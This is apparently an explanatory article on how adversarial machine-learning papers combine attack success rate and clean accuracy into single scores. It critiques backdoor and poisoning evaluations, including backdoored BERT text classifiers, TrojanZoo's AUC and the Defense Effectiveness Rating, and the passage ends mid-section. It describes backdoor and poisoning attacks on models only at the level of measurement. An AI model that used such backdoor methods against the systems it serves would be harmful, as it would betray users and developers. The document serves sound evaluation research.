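# Combining attack success and clean accuracy into one score in adversarial machine learning

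## The two measurements and the ways to combine them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them. Researchers usually report two numbers, how well a model does on ordinary inputs and how often an attack on it works. Defenses that make attacks less successful often make the model worse on ordinary inputs. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) cites a defense that adds random noise to every image. It raised the share of images that survived a strong attack by almost 13 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by almost 30. It is not obvious whether that is a good trade, and researchers who want a ranking often use a composite score, one number computed from both measurements. The ranking then depends on the formula and also on which inputs each measurement counts, a choice that readers notice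 less.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks first by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time so that the trained model gets it wrong. In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) put black and white stickers on real road signs. A classifier that had identified all the clean signs correctly misclassified the stickered ones as other signs.

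In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a spammer might slip misleading messages into the mail that a spam filter learns from. NIST dates the discovery of poisoning attacks on spam classifiers to 2008.

A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels any image containing a small symbol as "stop". Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, though some edit the model's weights directly. Either way, they must later add the trigger to the input, so a test of a backdoor needs two sets of inputs, one with the trigger and one without.

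### Three formulas

Take a test set of $N$ inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to $x$. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}{N}$$

Now let $x_i'$ be the attacked version of $x_i$. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack:

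$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i') = y_i\}}{N}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i \in S : \text{the attacker gets the intended result on } x_i'\}}{\#S}$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs counted, which differs between papers. The intended result also varies, since an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label $t$. Robust accuracy and ASR apply only to the attack used to measure them. For instance, Zimmer and colleagues limit the attacker to 20,000 queries on small images and cap the distortion. Looser limits could lower robust accuracy but not raise it.

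Tests of language models and agents put utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, in the place of clean accuracy.

### When robust accuracy equals one minus ASR

When the attack success rate (ASR) of an untargeted evasion attack is computed over all inputs, every attacked input is either classified correctly or counted as a success for the attacker. Robust accuracy therefore equals 1 − ASR, which is how Zimmer and colleagues define it.

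The identity fails for targeted attacks, because a classifier can give an input a label that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. Zhao and Stamm attacked 90 signs, aiming to have each one classified as a particular other sign. The classifier got all 90 wrong, so its robust accuracy was zero, but it labeled only 86 of them (95.56%) as the intended target. Subtracting that targeted success rate from one would give a robust accuracy of 4.44% instead of zero.

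Backdoor attacks are usually targeted, so they have the same problem. Suppose a model sees 100 triggered images and classifies 60 correctly, 25 as the target class and 15 as other classes. A defense then garbles the images, and the model classifies 40 correctly, 5 as the target class and 55 as other classes. One minus ASR has risen from 75% to 95%, while robust accuracy has fallen from 60% to 40%. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) avoids this confusion by counting the triggered images that stay correct separately from those that reach the target class. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also reports accuracy on poisoned inputs separately from ASR.

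When a classifier has only two classes, every mistake on an input from the non-target class puts that input in the target class. *WeDef* (2022), a paper on text classifiers, derives from this that a model without a backdoor, on which the trigger has no effect, has an ASR of one minus its accuracy. A clean model that is 80% accurate thus has an ASR of 20% from its ordinary mistakes. A composite score that uses both numbers therefore penalizes the same mistakes twice.

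### Which inputs count

Some papers attack every test input, others only inputs that the model first classified correctly. The second rule has a point, since an attacker need not do anything to an image that the model already gets wrong. But the result is no longer on the same scale as clean accuracy. Zimmer and colleagues measure clean accuracy on the whole test set and robust accuracy on 100 images that the undefended classifier had got right. For an undefended classifier on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, they report clean accuracy of 0.81 and robust accuracy of 0.97 against one attack, as if the attack had helped. If the images that the classifier got wrong stay wrong under attack, the two scales convert as follows:

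$$\text{robust accuracy on all inputs} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR on correctly classified inputs})$$

That gives about 0.79. A plain average of the two measurements is 0.89 with the published figures and 0.80 after conversion. The sample is also small. With 100 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many competing defenses.

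Measuring the ASR of a backdoor requires deciding whether to count inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target is "truck", a triggered image of a truck that the model classifies as a truck doesn't show that the attack worked. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) and *BITE* (2022), which deals with text, both exclude such inputs. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues published covers the whole test distribution, so it includes them. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect model without a backdoor has an ASR of 0% if these inputs are excluded and 10% if they are included. With two equal classes, the second figure would be 50%. The choice makes little difference for strong attacks, since with ten classes an ASR of 95% without the target class becomes at most 95.5% with it, but it matters at the low ASRs where people compare defenses.

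Some published tables show signs that target-class images were left in the count. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) includes results for how clean models classify triggered images, and several entries are exactly 10.00% on ten-class datasets and 1.00% on a hundred-class dataset. This is roughly what one would expect if those images had been included.

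A third practice is to count only triggered images from one source class, such as ships that the attacker wants classified as trucks. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) does this, and confusingly calls the class that carries the trigger the "target" class. The paper also reports a "poison success" rate for poisoning attacks that aim at a single test image. Each of these trials either succeeds or fails, so the rate is a percentage of trials rather than of images.

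### Raw ASR and ASR above a clean model

A trigger can change a model's answer without any backdoor. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied text attacks that use a style as the trigger, such as rewriting a sentence as poetry. On a hate-speech dataset, a backdoored version of the language model BERT assigned the target label to 90.04% of the poetic sentences. A clean BERT, trained on unpoisoned data, assigned it to 88.55%. Some rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and others had changed meaning, so the target label was now correct. For a cruder attack that inserts a fixed trigger into movie reviews, the rates were 100% for the backdoored model and 8.92% for the clean one.

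Their remedy is to subtract the clean model's ASR from the backdoored model's on the same triggered inputs, which gives 1.49 points for the poetry and 91.08 for the fixed trigger. This subtraction can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) reports an ASR of 0.95 for turning automobiles into trucks in one image classifier and 0.93 for turning ships into trucks in another. Clean models made the same mistakes on the same triggered images at rates of 0.91 and 0.33. The automobile attack therefore has a slightly higher raw ASR but a much smaller difference, 0.04 compared with 0.60 for the ship attack, and 0.04 is within the reported uncertainty.

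Subtraction has two weaknesses. First, it leaves little room for improvement when the clean model already fails often. In one of the medical-image pairs of Eggen and colleagues, the clean model fails 96% of the time, so no backdoor can add more than 4 points. Second, taking the absolute value of the difference, as Shen, Jiang and colleagues do, counts a failure as a success when the backdoored model does worse for the attacker than the clean one. In one masked-image experiment of Shen, He and colleagues, the backdoored model had an ASR of 0.00% and the clean model 57.61%. The signed difference is −57.61 points, but the absolute difference would rate this as a respectable attack.

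### Who wants which number high

A backdoor attacker wants both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy to be high. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) names these as the two goals of such an attack, and *BITE* explains that clean accuracy measures stealth, because a model that does badly on ordinary inputs would arouse suspicion. A defender wants high clean accuracy and low ASR. An attacker who aims to ruin the model for everyone, which NIST classes as an attack on availability, wants low clean accuracy and needs no trigger or target label.

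A composite score therefore depends on whose goal it measures. The sum of clean accuracy and ASR makes sense for a backdoor attacker but is useless to a defender, who would want clean accuracy minus ASR. An availability attacker's only goal is to lower clean accuracy, so both formulas give clean accuracy the wrong sign for that attacker. The formulas below are written from the defender's perspective.

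### The generic combinations

Write $A$ for clean accuracy and $R$ for resistance to attack, which may be robust accuracy or 1 − ASR. Both run from 0 to 1. Most composite scores build on one of a few forms:

- the difference, $A - \text{ASR}$
- the weighted mean, $wA + (1-w)R$, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1
- the product, $AR$
- the geometric mean, $\sqrt{AR}$
- the harmonic mean, $2AR/(A+R)$
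- the area under a curve that shows accuracy against the strength of the attack, with clean accuracy as the point at strength zero
- a limit on one number and a ranking by the other, for instance the highest $R$ among defenses with $A$ of at least 0.90

Some of these scores always rank defenses in the same order. If $R$ is 1 − ASR, the difference equals $A + R - 1$, so it gives the same ranking as the mean with equal weights. The geometric mean gives the same ranking as the product.

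Scores such as the Defense Effectiveness Rating for backdoor defenses and Net Resilient Performance for AI agents combine the same two kinds of measurement.

### Dominance and the exchange rate

Some comparisons need no formula. One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measurements and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no available result dominates. Zimmer and colleagues require only that a result be "at least as good" on both. Taken literally, that condition makes every result dominate itself and leaves the frontier empty, which is plainly not what they meant.

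Suppose a made-up defense called Light has 94% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, and another called Heavy has 80% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. Any sensible score will rank a third defense with 79% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy below Heavy, because Heavy beats it on both measurements. Dominance can't rank Light against Heavy, because Light is 14 points higher on clean accuracy but 10 points lower on robust accuracy.

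A score that ranks Light first implies that the 14 points matter more than the 10, one that ranks Heavy first implies that they matter less, and a tie implies that they matter equally. The four percentages don't determine which is right. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* reasonably says that this depends on the application and the threat model, but choosing a formula with fixed weights means making that judgment before anyone has named an application.

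The exchange rate states that judgment as a number: how many points of clean accuracy a composite score treats as worth one point of attack resistance. For a smooth score $s(A,R)$ and small changes it is

$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{\partial s/\partial R}{\partial s/\partial A}$$

Light and Heavy break even at 14/10, or 1.4, on a score with a constant rate.

| Score | Exchange rate | Light | Heavy | Ahead |
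|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Light |
| Mean, $w = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | Light |
| Mean, $w = 0.4$ | 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.620 | Heavy |
| Product | $A/R$ | 0.376 | 0.400 | Heavy |
| Geometric mean | $A/R$ | 0.613 | 0.632 | Heavy |
| Harmonic mean | $(A/R)^2$ | 0.561 | 0.615 | Heavy |
| Highest $R$ with $A \geq 0.90$ | none | 0.40 | excluded | Light |

With the product and the harmonic mean, the exchange rate between robust and clean accuracy depends on their values. At Light's accuracies, a point of robust accuracy is worth 2.35 points of clean accuracy under the product and about 5.5 under the harmonic mean. Both formulas give more weight to whichever number is lower, usually robust accuracy, and the harmonic mean does so much more strongly.

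In an area-under-the-curve score, the choice of attack strengths implicitly sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. If an author averages accuracy over eleven evenly spaced strengths, including zero, clean accuracy has a weight of one eleventh. A gain of one point at every attacked strength then outweighs any loss of less than ten points on clean inputs.

A limit on lost clean accuracy does not set a single rate for trading accuracy against attack success rate (ASR). Eggen and colleagues use such a limit when they test pruning, clipping and added noise as defenses against their backdoor. Each defense may reduce clean accuracy by at most 5%, and they then compare the ASR that remains. Accuracy lost within the limit does not affect a defense's ranking, but a defense that exceeds the limit is excluded no matter how much it lowers the ASR.

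The counting rules can also change which model scores higher, even when the formula, the models and the attack stay the same. Suppose the author measures resistance only on inputs that each defended model first classifies correctly. Light's resistance rises from 40% to 42.6% (40/94), and Heavy's rises from 50% to 62.5% (50/80). The equal-weight mean, which had Light ahead by 0.67 to 0.65, now has Heavy ahead by 0.71 to 0.68.

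## How attack papers report success and clean accuracy

Papers that propose backdoor attacks rarely compute a composite score. Most report attack success rate (ASR) in one column and either clean accuracy or its drop relative to a model trained on clean data in another. They call the attack successful if the ASR is high and the drop is small. This also combines the two numbers, but the cut-offs differ between papers, and some papers never state them.

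Neither attack success rate (ASR) nor clean accuracy is enough alone. A classifier that labels every image a truck has an ASR of 100% if "truck" is the target, with or without a trigger. Its clean accuracy reveals the problem, since it is only 10% with ten classes of equal size. *ELBA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on large language models, criticizes existing benchmarks for looking only at ASR.

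### Rules for calling an attack successful

In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) tested a defense that searches training data for poisoned images. A backdoor that doesn't work is a poor test of such a defense, so they count an attack as successful if its ASR is above 0.90 and the poisoned model's clean accuracy is similar to a clean model's. The difference in accuracy was below 0.01 in their experiments, but it is unclear from their wording whether 0.01 was the cut-off, which would be strict, or just the largest difference they saw.

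*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for testing backdoor attacks and defenses, limits the loss of clean accuracy but sets no minimum ASR. It allows a loss of 3% in several comparisons and 5% when the trigger is a single pixel. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) states no cut-offs. It refers to clean performance falling "below an acceptable threshold" and calls a group of ASRs "very low (below 50%)", although two of them are 73.0% and 80.2%. Requiring only that ASR exceed 50% would be looser than any of these limits. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition, set a minimum ASR of 97%.

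These rules lead to different conclusions about a result in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* by Khan and Abusaqer (2026). They planted a backdoor in a simple classifier (a linear support vector machine) that sorted small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. With 20% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 99.39%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.30 points, from 76.65% to 73.35%.

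| Rule | Verdict on this attack |
|---|---|
| ASR above 0.5 | succeeds |
| ASR above 0.90 and accuracy loss below 1 point | fails |
| Accuracy loss of at most 3 points, then compare ASRs | excluded |
| Accuracy loss of at most 5 points, then compare ASRs | admitted |

Khan and Abusaqer ran 18 backdoor experiments, and 16 of them satisfy the strict rule of Guo and colleagues. Both papers exclude target-class images from the ASR, so the rule and the results measure it the same way. One of the two failures is a support vector machine trained on handwritten digits, which lost 1.15 points of accuracy. A different classifier, trained on clothing images, passed with a loss of 0.95 points. On test sets of 2,000 images, these losses are 23 and 19 images. A single accuracy figure of this size has a standard error of more than 0.8 points. The difference between two models tested on the same images varies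 less than that, but the four-image gap between these losses still means very little.

The rule for which attacks count as successful also affects the results for defenses. Guo and colleagues measured their defense only on successful attacks. An attack that poisons very few images may work less often and leave fewer poisoned images for the defense to find. Such an attack might be excluded at a threshold of 0.90 but included at 0.5. A defense's average detection rate can therefore change with the threshold, even if the defense and the attacks stay the same.

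### Trading clean accuracy for attack success

A threshold judges one operating point. An attacker can often move to another by poisoning more or less of the training data. Doan and colleagues tested this with Marksman, an attack that lets the attacker choose any target class at test time instead of fixing one in advance. They compared it with simpler attacks that they had adapted to the same purpose, including PatchMT, whose triggers are small patches, and WaNetMT, whose triggers are slight distortions of the whole image. Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, include these:

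| Attack | Training data poisoned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchMT | 10% | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| PatchMT | 50% | 0.882 | 0.990 |
| WaNetMT | 10% | 0.894 | 0.308 |
| WaNetMT | 50% | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Marksman | 10% | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Marksman | 50% | 0.941 | 1.000 |

When poisoning increases from 10% to 50%, PatchMT gains 50.3 points of ASR and loses 5.1 points of clean accuracy, or about ten points of ASR for each point of accuracy. The sum of ASR and clean accuracy, a natural score for a backdoor attacker, rises from 1.420 to 1.872, so the heavier poisoning scores higher. A 3-point limit on accuracy loss allows only the lighter poisoning. The strict rule of Guo and colleagues rejects both, because the ASR is too low at 10% and the accuracy loss is too large at 50%.

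Some attacks avoid this trade-off. Marksman's results hardly change between the two settings, and Doan and colleagues found them similarly steady across poisoning rates from 5% to 50%. WaNetMT does better on both measurements at 50% than at 10%.

Whether WaNetMT or PatchMT is the better attack depends on the poisoning rate. PatchMT does better on both attack success and clean accuracy at 10%, but WaNetMT does better on both at 50%, so any sensible composite score would reverse their ranking between the two rates. Someone who tested at only one rate would see a clear winner and have no reason to suspect that the order could change.

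The table in *Marksman Backdoor* also shows why a paper should print clean accuracy and not just the loss. Adding each printed loss to the corresponding accuracy gives the accuracy of the clean model used for comparison, which differs between attacks. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.940 for PatchMT and WaNetMT but 0.948 for Marksman. Marksman's printed loss of 0.007 at the 50% rate would be a gain of 0.001 if measured from 0.940. On a set of traffic signs at the same rate, the difference favors Marksman, because its loss is measured from 0.987 and PatchMT's from 0.994.

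### TrojanZoo's area under the curve

Pang and colleagues argue that a single ASR and a single accuracy loss don't describe how well an attack can trade one for the other. TrojanZoo therefore includes a score for the whole trade-off, the efficacy-specificity AUC (area under the curve). Efficacy means ASR, and specificity means that the attack does little damage on clean inputs.

They trace the curve by varying the share of triggered images in the training data, with each share giving one operating point. They keep the loss of clean accuracy within 3%, then rescale ASR and accuracy loss to run from 0 to 1, separately for each attack. The curve plots rescaled ASR against rescaled loss.

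Write $a(c)$ for the ASR at an accuracy loss of $c$, and suppose that the rescaling turns the lowest value in the sweep into 0 and the highest into 1. The area is then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}\int_{c_{\min}}^{c_{\max}}\frac{a(c)-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\,dc = \frac{\bar a-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average ASR over the range of losses. If each additional point of lost accuracy buys the same amount of ASR, the curve is a straight line and the area is 0.5. If the attacker gets nearly the whole gain for a very small loss, the area is close to 1. A larger area is therefore better for the attacker.

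The text of the paper that Pang and colleagues published in December 2020 says that a smaller area means a better trade-off, and that an attack called Input-Model Co-optimization has the smallest area. But the paper's graph gives that attack an area of 0.966, the largest of the seven. The text probably describes a graph with the axes swapped, where each area would be one minus the printed value and this attack's would be 0.034, the smallest. The 2022 version repeats the claim that a smaller area is better. Anyone who applied that rule to the printed values would rank all seven attacks backwards.

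The areas are below, together with ASRs from a separate table for the same dataset and trigger settings.

| Attack | ASR | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Input-Model Co-optimization | 100.0% | 0.966 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 52.1% | 0.931 |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 0.903 |
| BadNet | 72.4% | 0.852 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 11.5% | 0.852 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 0.850 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 74.3% | 0.837 |

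Latent Backdoor has an ASR of 100% and Targeted Backdoor has an ASR of 11.5%, yet their areas are almost identical because the rescaling sets each attack's highest ASR to 1, however low it is. Targeted Backdoor's ASR is barely above the 10% that a clean model can reach when target-class images are counted.

The area also doesn't show where on the curve the gain lies. One attack might get 85% of its possible gain immediately and the rest only at the maximum accuracy loss, while another gets nothing over the first 15% of the loss range and then everything at once. Both have an area of 0.85. If the range is 3 points of accuracy and the attacker can accept a loss of only 0.3 points, the first attack gets 85% of its possible gain and the second gets none.

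The range of accuracy losses also affects the area. Suppose an attack's ASR rises steadily from 0 to 100% over the first point of lost accuracy and then stays there. Its area is 0.50 if the sweep stops at a loss of 1 point, 0.83 at 3 points and 0.90 at 5, because a longer flat stretch raises the average.

The area is undefined for an attack whose ASR never changes, because the formula divides by the difference between the attack's highest and lowest ASR. Marksman had an ASR of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 at both 10% and 50% poisoning. If its ASR stayed at 1.000 throughout the sweep, the score could not be used to rate it, even though 1.000 is the highest possible ASR.

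Measurement error is a further problem. Pang and colleagues average over ten models, testing each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. If their clean accuracies come from those 1,000 clean images, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is large relative to the horizontal axis, which covers at most 3 points, and the rescaling depends on the most extreme values in the sweep.

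A simpler score would leave ASR unscaled and average it over a fixed range of clean accuracy losses, such as 0 to 3 points. If an attack never loses 3 points, the author could extend its curve to 3 points at its highest ASR. Targeted Backdoor would then score far below Latent Backdoor, and Marksman would score near 1. The average still wouldn't show at which losses ASR rises, so the author would need to print the curve as well.

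### Attacks with different goals

The scores above suit a backdoor attacker, who wants clean accuracy to stay high, but not label flipping, an attack on availability in which the attacker gives some training images wrong labels. The version Khan and Abusaqer tested has no target class and therefore no ASR, so the loss of clean accuracy measures its success.

They tried both attacks on three classifiers, with 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data poisoned. On the clothing pictures at 20%, the results were as follows, with losses in points of clean accuracy:

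| Classifier | Loss from label flipping | Loss from backdoor | Backdoor ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.67% |
| Linear support vector machine | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.39% |
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100.00% |

A large loss of clean accuracy is a success for label flipping but a flaw in a backdoor. If every attack is scored by adding clean accuracy and ASR, and label flipping is given an ASR of zero, label flipping scores 0.707 against the support vector machine and 0.844 against the random forest, even though it did almost nothing to the random forest. Subtracting clean accuracy instead fixes this but makes the score wrong for backdoors. With 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor in the support vector machine lowered accuracy by 0.25 points and had an ASR of 99.50%. Both results are better for the attacker than those of the 20% version in the table, but the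 20% version would score higher if accuracy were subtracted.

Even if each attack had its own formula, with the sign that fits its goal, the scores would not share a scale. The measurements don't determine whether a 6-point fall in accuracy for every user is worse than a backdoor that works 99% of the time for one attacker. Khan and Abusaqer call backdoor poisoning the more dangerous of the two because it succeeds almost every time and is hard to notice. That is reasonable for a system where a single chosen mistake could do serious harm, but an attacker who wants to shut down a public service would gain little from the same backdoor.

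The goal also affects which classifier looks safest. The random forest lost at most 0.75 points to label flipping in any experiment, but its backdoor ASR was 100% in five of six. Its resistance to label flipping gave it no protection against the backdoor. The backdoor worked almost as well on the other two classifiers, so these results are little evidence that random forests are especially vulnerable. The experiments used one fixed random seed, so some differences may be noise. For instance, label flipping hurt the support vector machine 0.60 points more at 10% than at 20%.

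Some poisoning attacks aim at a single test image and need no trigger. In a test set of 10,000 images, misclassifying that one image lowers clean accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Adding clean accuracy to the success rate would therefore give almost no further information about whether such attacks met their goal.

Attackers also don't always want the highest possible ASR, since a backdoor that works only some of the time may be harder to notice.

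### Unequal poisoning budgets

Published results for two attacks with the same goal may come from very different tests. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) recreated the original tests of four attacks as closely as they could. They ran 100 trials of each attack, choosing the images and the trained starting model at random. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, each target a single image without a trigger, and the other two are backdoors.

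| Attack | Poisoned images | Training images | Share poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 500 | 1% | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 86% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 800 | 50,000 | 1.6% | 69% |

Papers usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. The convex polytope attack and the clean-label backdoor both poison 1%, which is 5 images for the first and 500 for the second. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that tests at the same percentage aren't necessarily comparable, because an attack's success rate can depend strongly on the size of the training set.

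The defender's training also differed across papers, from retraining only the last layer of an existing model for the convex polytope attack to training a whole model from scratch for the clean-label backdoor. The papers allowed different amounts of change to each poisoned image, and the original feature collision attack had no fixed limit. Some of its "clean-label" images, which should look natural and correctly labeled, were unrecognizable.

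Small changes to the setup had large effects on success rates. In the original tests, feature collision was 4 points ahead of convex polytope, which is within the statistical error for 100 trials. When the defender randomly flipped and cropped the training images, a standard practice, success fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for convex polytope, a gap of 32 points. The hidden trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% on a more widely used type of neural network.

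All of these differences carry over into a composite score. If one paper reports an ASR of 88% with 5 poisoned images and another reports 86% with 500, averaging each figure with clean accuracy doesn't make them comparable. The scores are comparable only if the attacks run on the same training data and kind of model, with the same number of poisoned images and the same limit on how much each image may change.

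The poisoning percentage has more than one definition. Doan and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the whole training set, while Guo and colleagues divide it by the number of training images labeled as the target class, including the poisoned ones. For a set of handwritten digits with 6,000 images in each of ten classes, a rate of 10% by the second definition means about 667 poisoned images, or 1.1% of the whole training set.

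## The Defense Effectiveness Rating for backdoor defenses

Papers on backdoor attacks mostly report attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy separately, but several papers on defenses combine them into the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* to test a defense called FT-SAM. The defender has a backdoored model and a small set of clean images, usually 5% as many as in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on those images, often fails because the model already fits them well, so its weights hardly change. FT-SAM forces larger changes, especially to large weights, which Zhu and colleagues found to be associated with the backdoor. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning lowered ASR from 97.71% to 82.22%, while FT-SAM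 lowered it to 4.91%. Both reduced clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

Zhu and colleagues compared nine defenses against ten attacks, which gives 90 pairs of results for one dataset. DER turns each pair into a single number:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{drop in ASR}) - \max(0,\ \text{drop in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

Both drops compare the model before the defense with the model after it. A drop in ASR raises the score, and an equal drop in accuracy lowers it by the same amount. The difference between the drops ranges from −1 to 1, so the formula adds one and halves the result to give a score from 0 to 1. A defense scores 1 if it reduces ASR from 100% to 0% without reducing accuracy, and 0 if it reduces accuracy from 100% to 0% without reducing ASR.

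The two max terms count any rise in accuracy or ASR as a drop of zero. Without them, the score could fall below 0 or exceed 1. Zhu and colleagues justify the terms by saying that accuracy and ASR rarely rise after a defense. Their own results suggest that rises in accuracy are not rare, since FT-SAM raised it for four of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

When a defense raises neither accuracy nor attack success rate (ASR), DER ranks defenses of the same backdoored model in the same order as accuracy minus ASR, so a one-point loss of accuracy cancels a one-point reduction in ASR. Each point of accuracy lost lowers DER by half a point, regardless of how accurate the model is or how much of the attack remains.

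### Scores for a ten-class model

A backdoored classifier might have ten classes of equal size, 92% clean accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The ASR here excludes images of the target class, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' work.

| What the defense does | Accuracy after | ASR after | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the backdoor at no cost | 92% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Removes most of the backdoor at no cost | 92% | 30% | 0.85 |
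| Removes the backdoor but loses 30 points of accuracy | 62% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Makes the model always answer one non-target class | 10% | 0% | 0.59 |
| Makes the model guess at random | 10% | 10% | 0.54 |
| Nothing | 92% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Makes the model always answer the target class | 10% | 100% | 0.09 |

A model that labels every image a frog is useless, but it scores 0.59, higher than the original model, because it never outputs the attacker's target label. Reading that score as a modest success would be a serious mistake. The case in the bottom row also occurs in practice. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) reports a case in which a pruning defense left a CIFAR-10 model with 10.23% accuracy, an ASR of 100% and a DER of 0.084. That model probably gave the target label to almost every image.

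A useless classifier that always answers one non-target class scores even higher on a harder dataset, because there is less accuracy to lose. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the backdoored models of Zhu and colleagues averaged 56.35% accuracy and an ASR of 89.64%. Replacing them with this classifier would give an average DER of about 0.67. i-BAU, a published defense, averaged 0.626 on the same models. It left ASR high, at 60.54%, but its models still had 52.42% accuracy and were somewhat useful.

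The tie at 0.85 is harder to judge. With the first defense, the attacker still succeeds on three images in ten, and with the second, an ordinary user gets a wrong answer on almost four in ten. A limit on lost accuracy would rule out the second defense, but DER scores the two equally in every application. Zhu and colleagues report a similar case on CIFAR-10. The defense NC cut ASR from 93.79% to 0.90% but also cut accuracy from 91.82% to 57.22%, for a DER of 0.791. A defense that left accuracy unchanged would get the same score if it cut ASR only to 35.5%.

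Halving also makes accuracy losses look small. Zhu and colleagues write that i-BAU sacrifices accuracy on CIFAR-10, "as evidenced by a low DER". But its average DER there is 0.935, the second highest of the nine defenses. Its accuracy did fall by about three points on average, but the evidence for that is in the accuracy column, not the DER.

### Accuracy gains count for nothing

Some backdoor attacks damage a model's ordinary performance, which a good defense can restore. One such attack, which Zhu and colleagues label CLA, left a CIFAR-10 model with 84.55% accuracy. The defenses they tested against it included FT-SAM and ANP, which prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in the model.

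| Defense | Accuracy | ASR | Accuracy minus ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 99.93% | −15.38 | 0.500 |
| ANP | 82.55% | 0.18% | 82.37 | 0.989 |
| FT-SAM | 90.72% | 3.52% | 87.20 | 0.982 |

FT-SAM's model is 8.17 points more accurate than ANP's, but its ASR is 3.34 points higher. At an exchange rate of 1 between accuracy and ASR, FT-SAM should rank well ahead. DER ranks ANP first because it ignores FT-SAM's accuracy gain of 6.17 points over the undefended model and counts only ANP's loss of 2 points.

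The ranking therefore depends on the undefended model, which nobody intends to use. If that model had been 92% accurate with the same ASR, and the two defended models were unchanged, FT-SAM would score 0.976 and ANP 0.952.

The results for another attack, SIG, show how much the undefended model's accuracy affects the score, even when the order of the defenses stays the same. In the main comparison, the undefended model has an accuracy of 84.49%. FT-SAM raises this to 91.16% and i-BAU to 85.87%. Because both are above the starting point, the gap of more than five points between them does not affect their scores, which are 0.985 and 0.983.

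A second table by Zhu and colleagues lists the same FT-SAM result for SIG, but with a DER of 0.968. The difference comes from the undefended model, which this table lists with an accuracy of 92.65% and an ASR of 95.89%. From SIG onward, the table's undefended results seem to be shifted by one column. With those figures, i-BAU would score 0.939, and the gap between it and FT-SAM would be about 0.03 instead of 0.003. Both tables print accuracy and ASR next to DER, so a reader can trace the discrepancy and recompute the scores, which would be impossible from DER alone.

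### Weak attacks and averages

A defense can't remove more ASR than the attack had to begin with. The highest possible DER is therefore

$$\text{DER}_{\max} = \frac{1 + \text{ASR before the defense}}{2}$$

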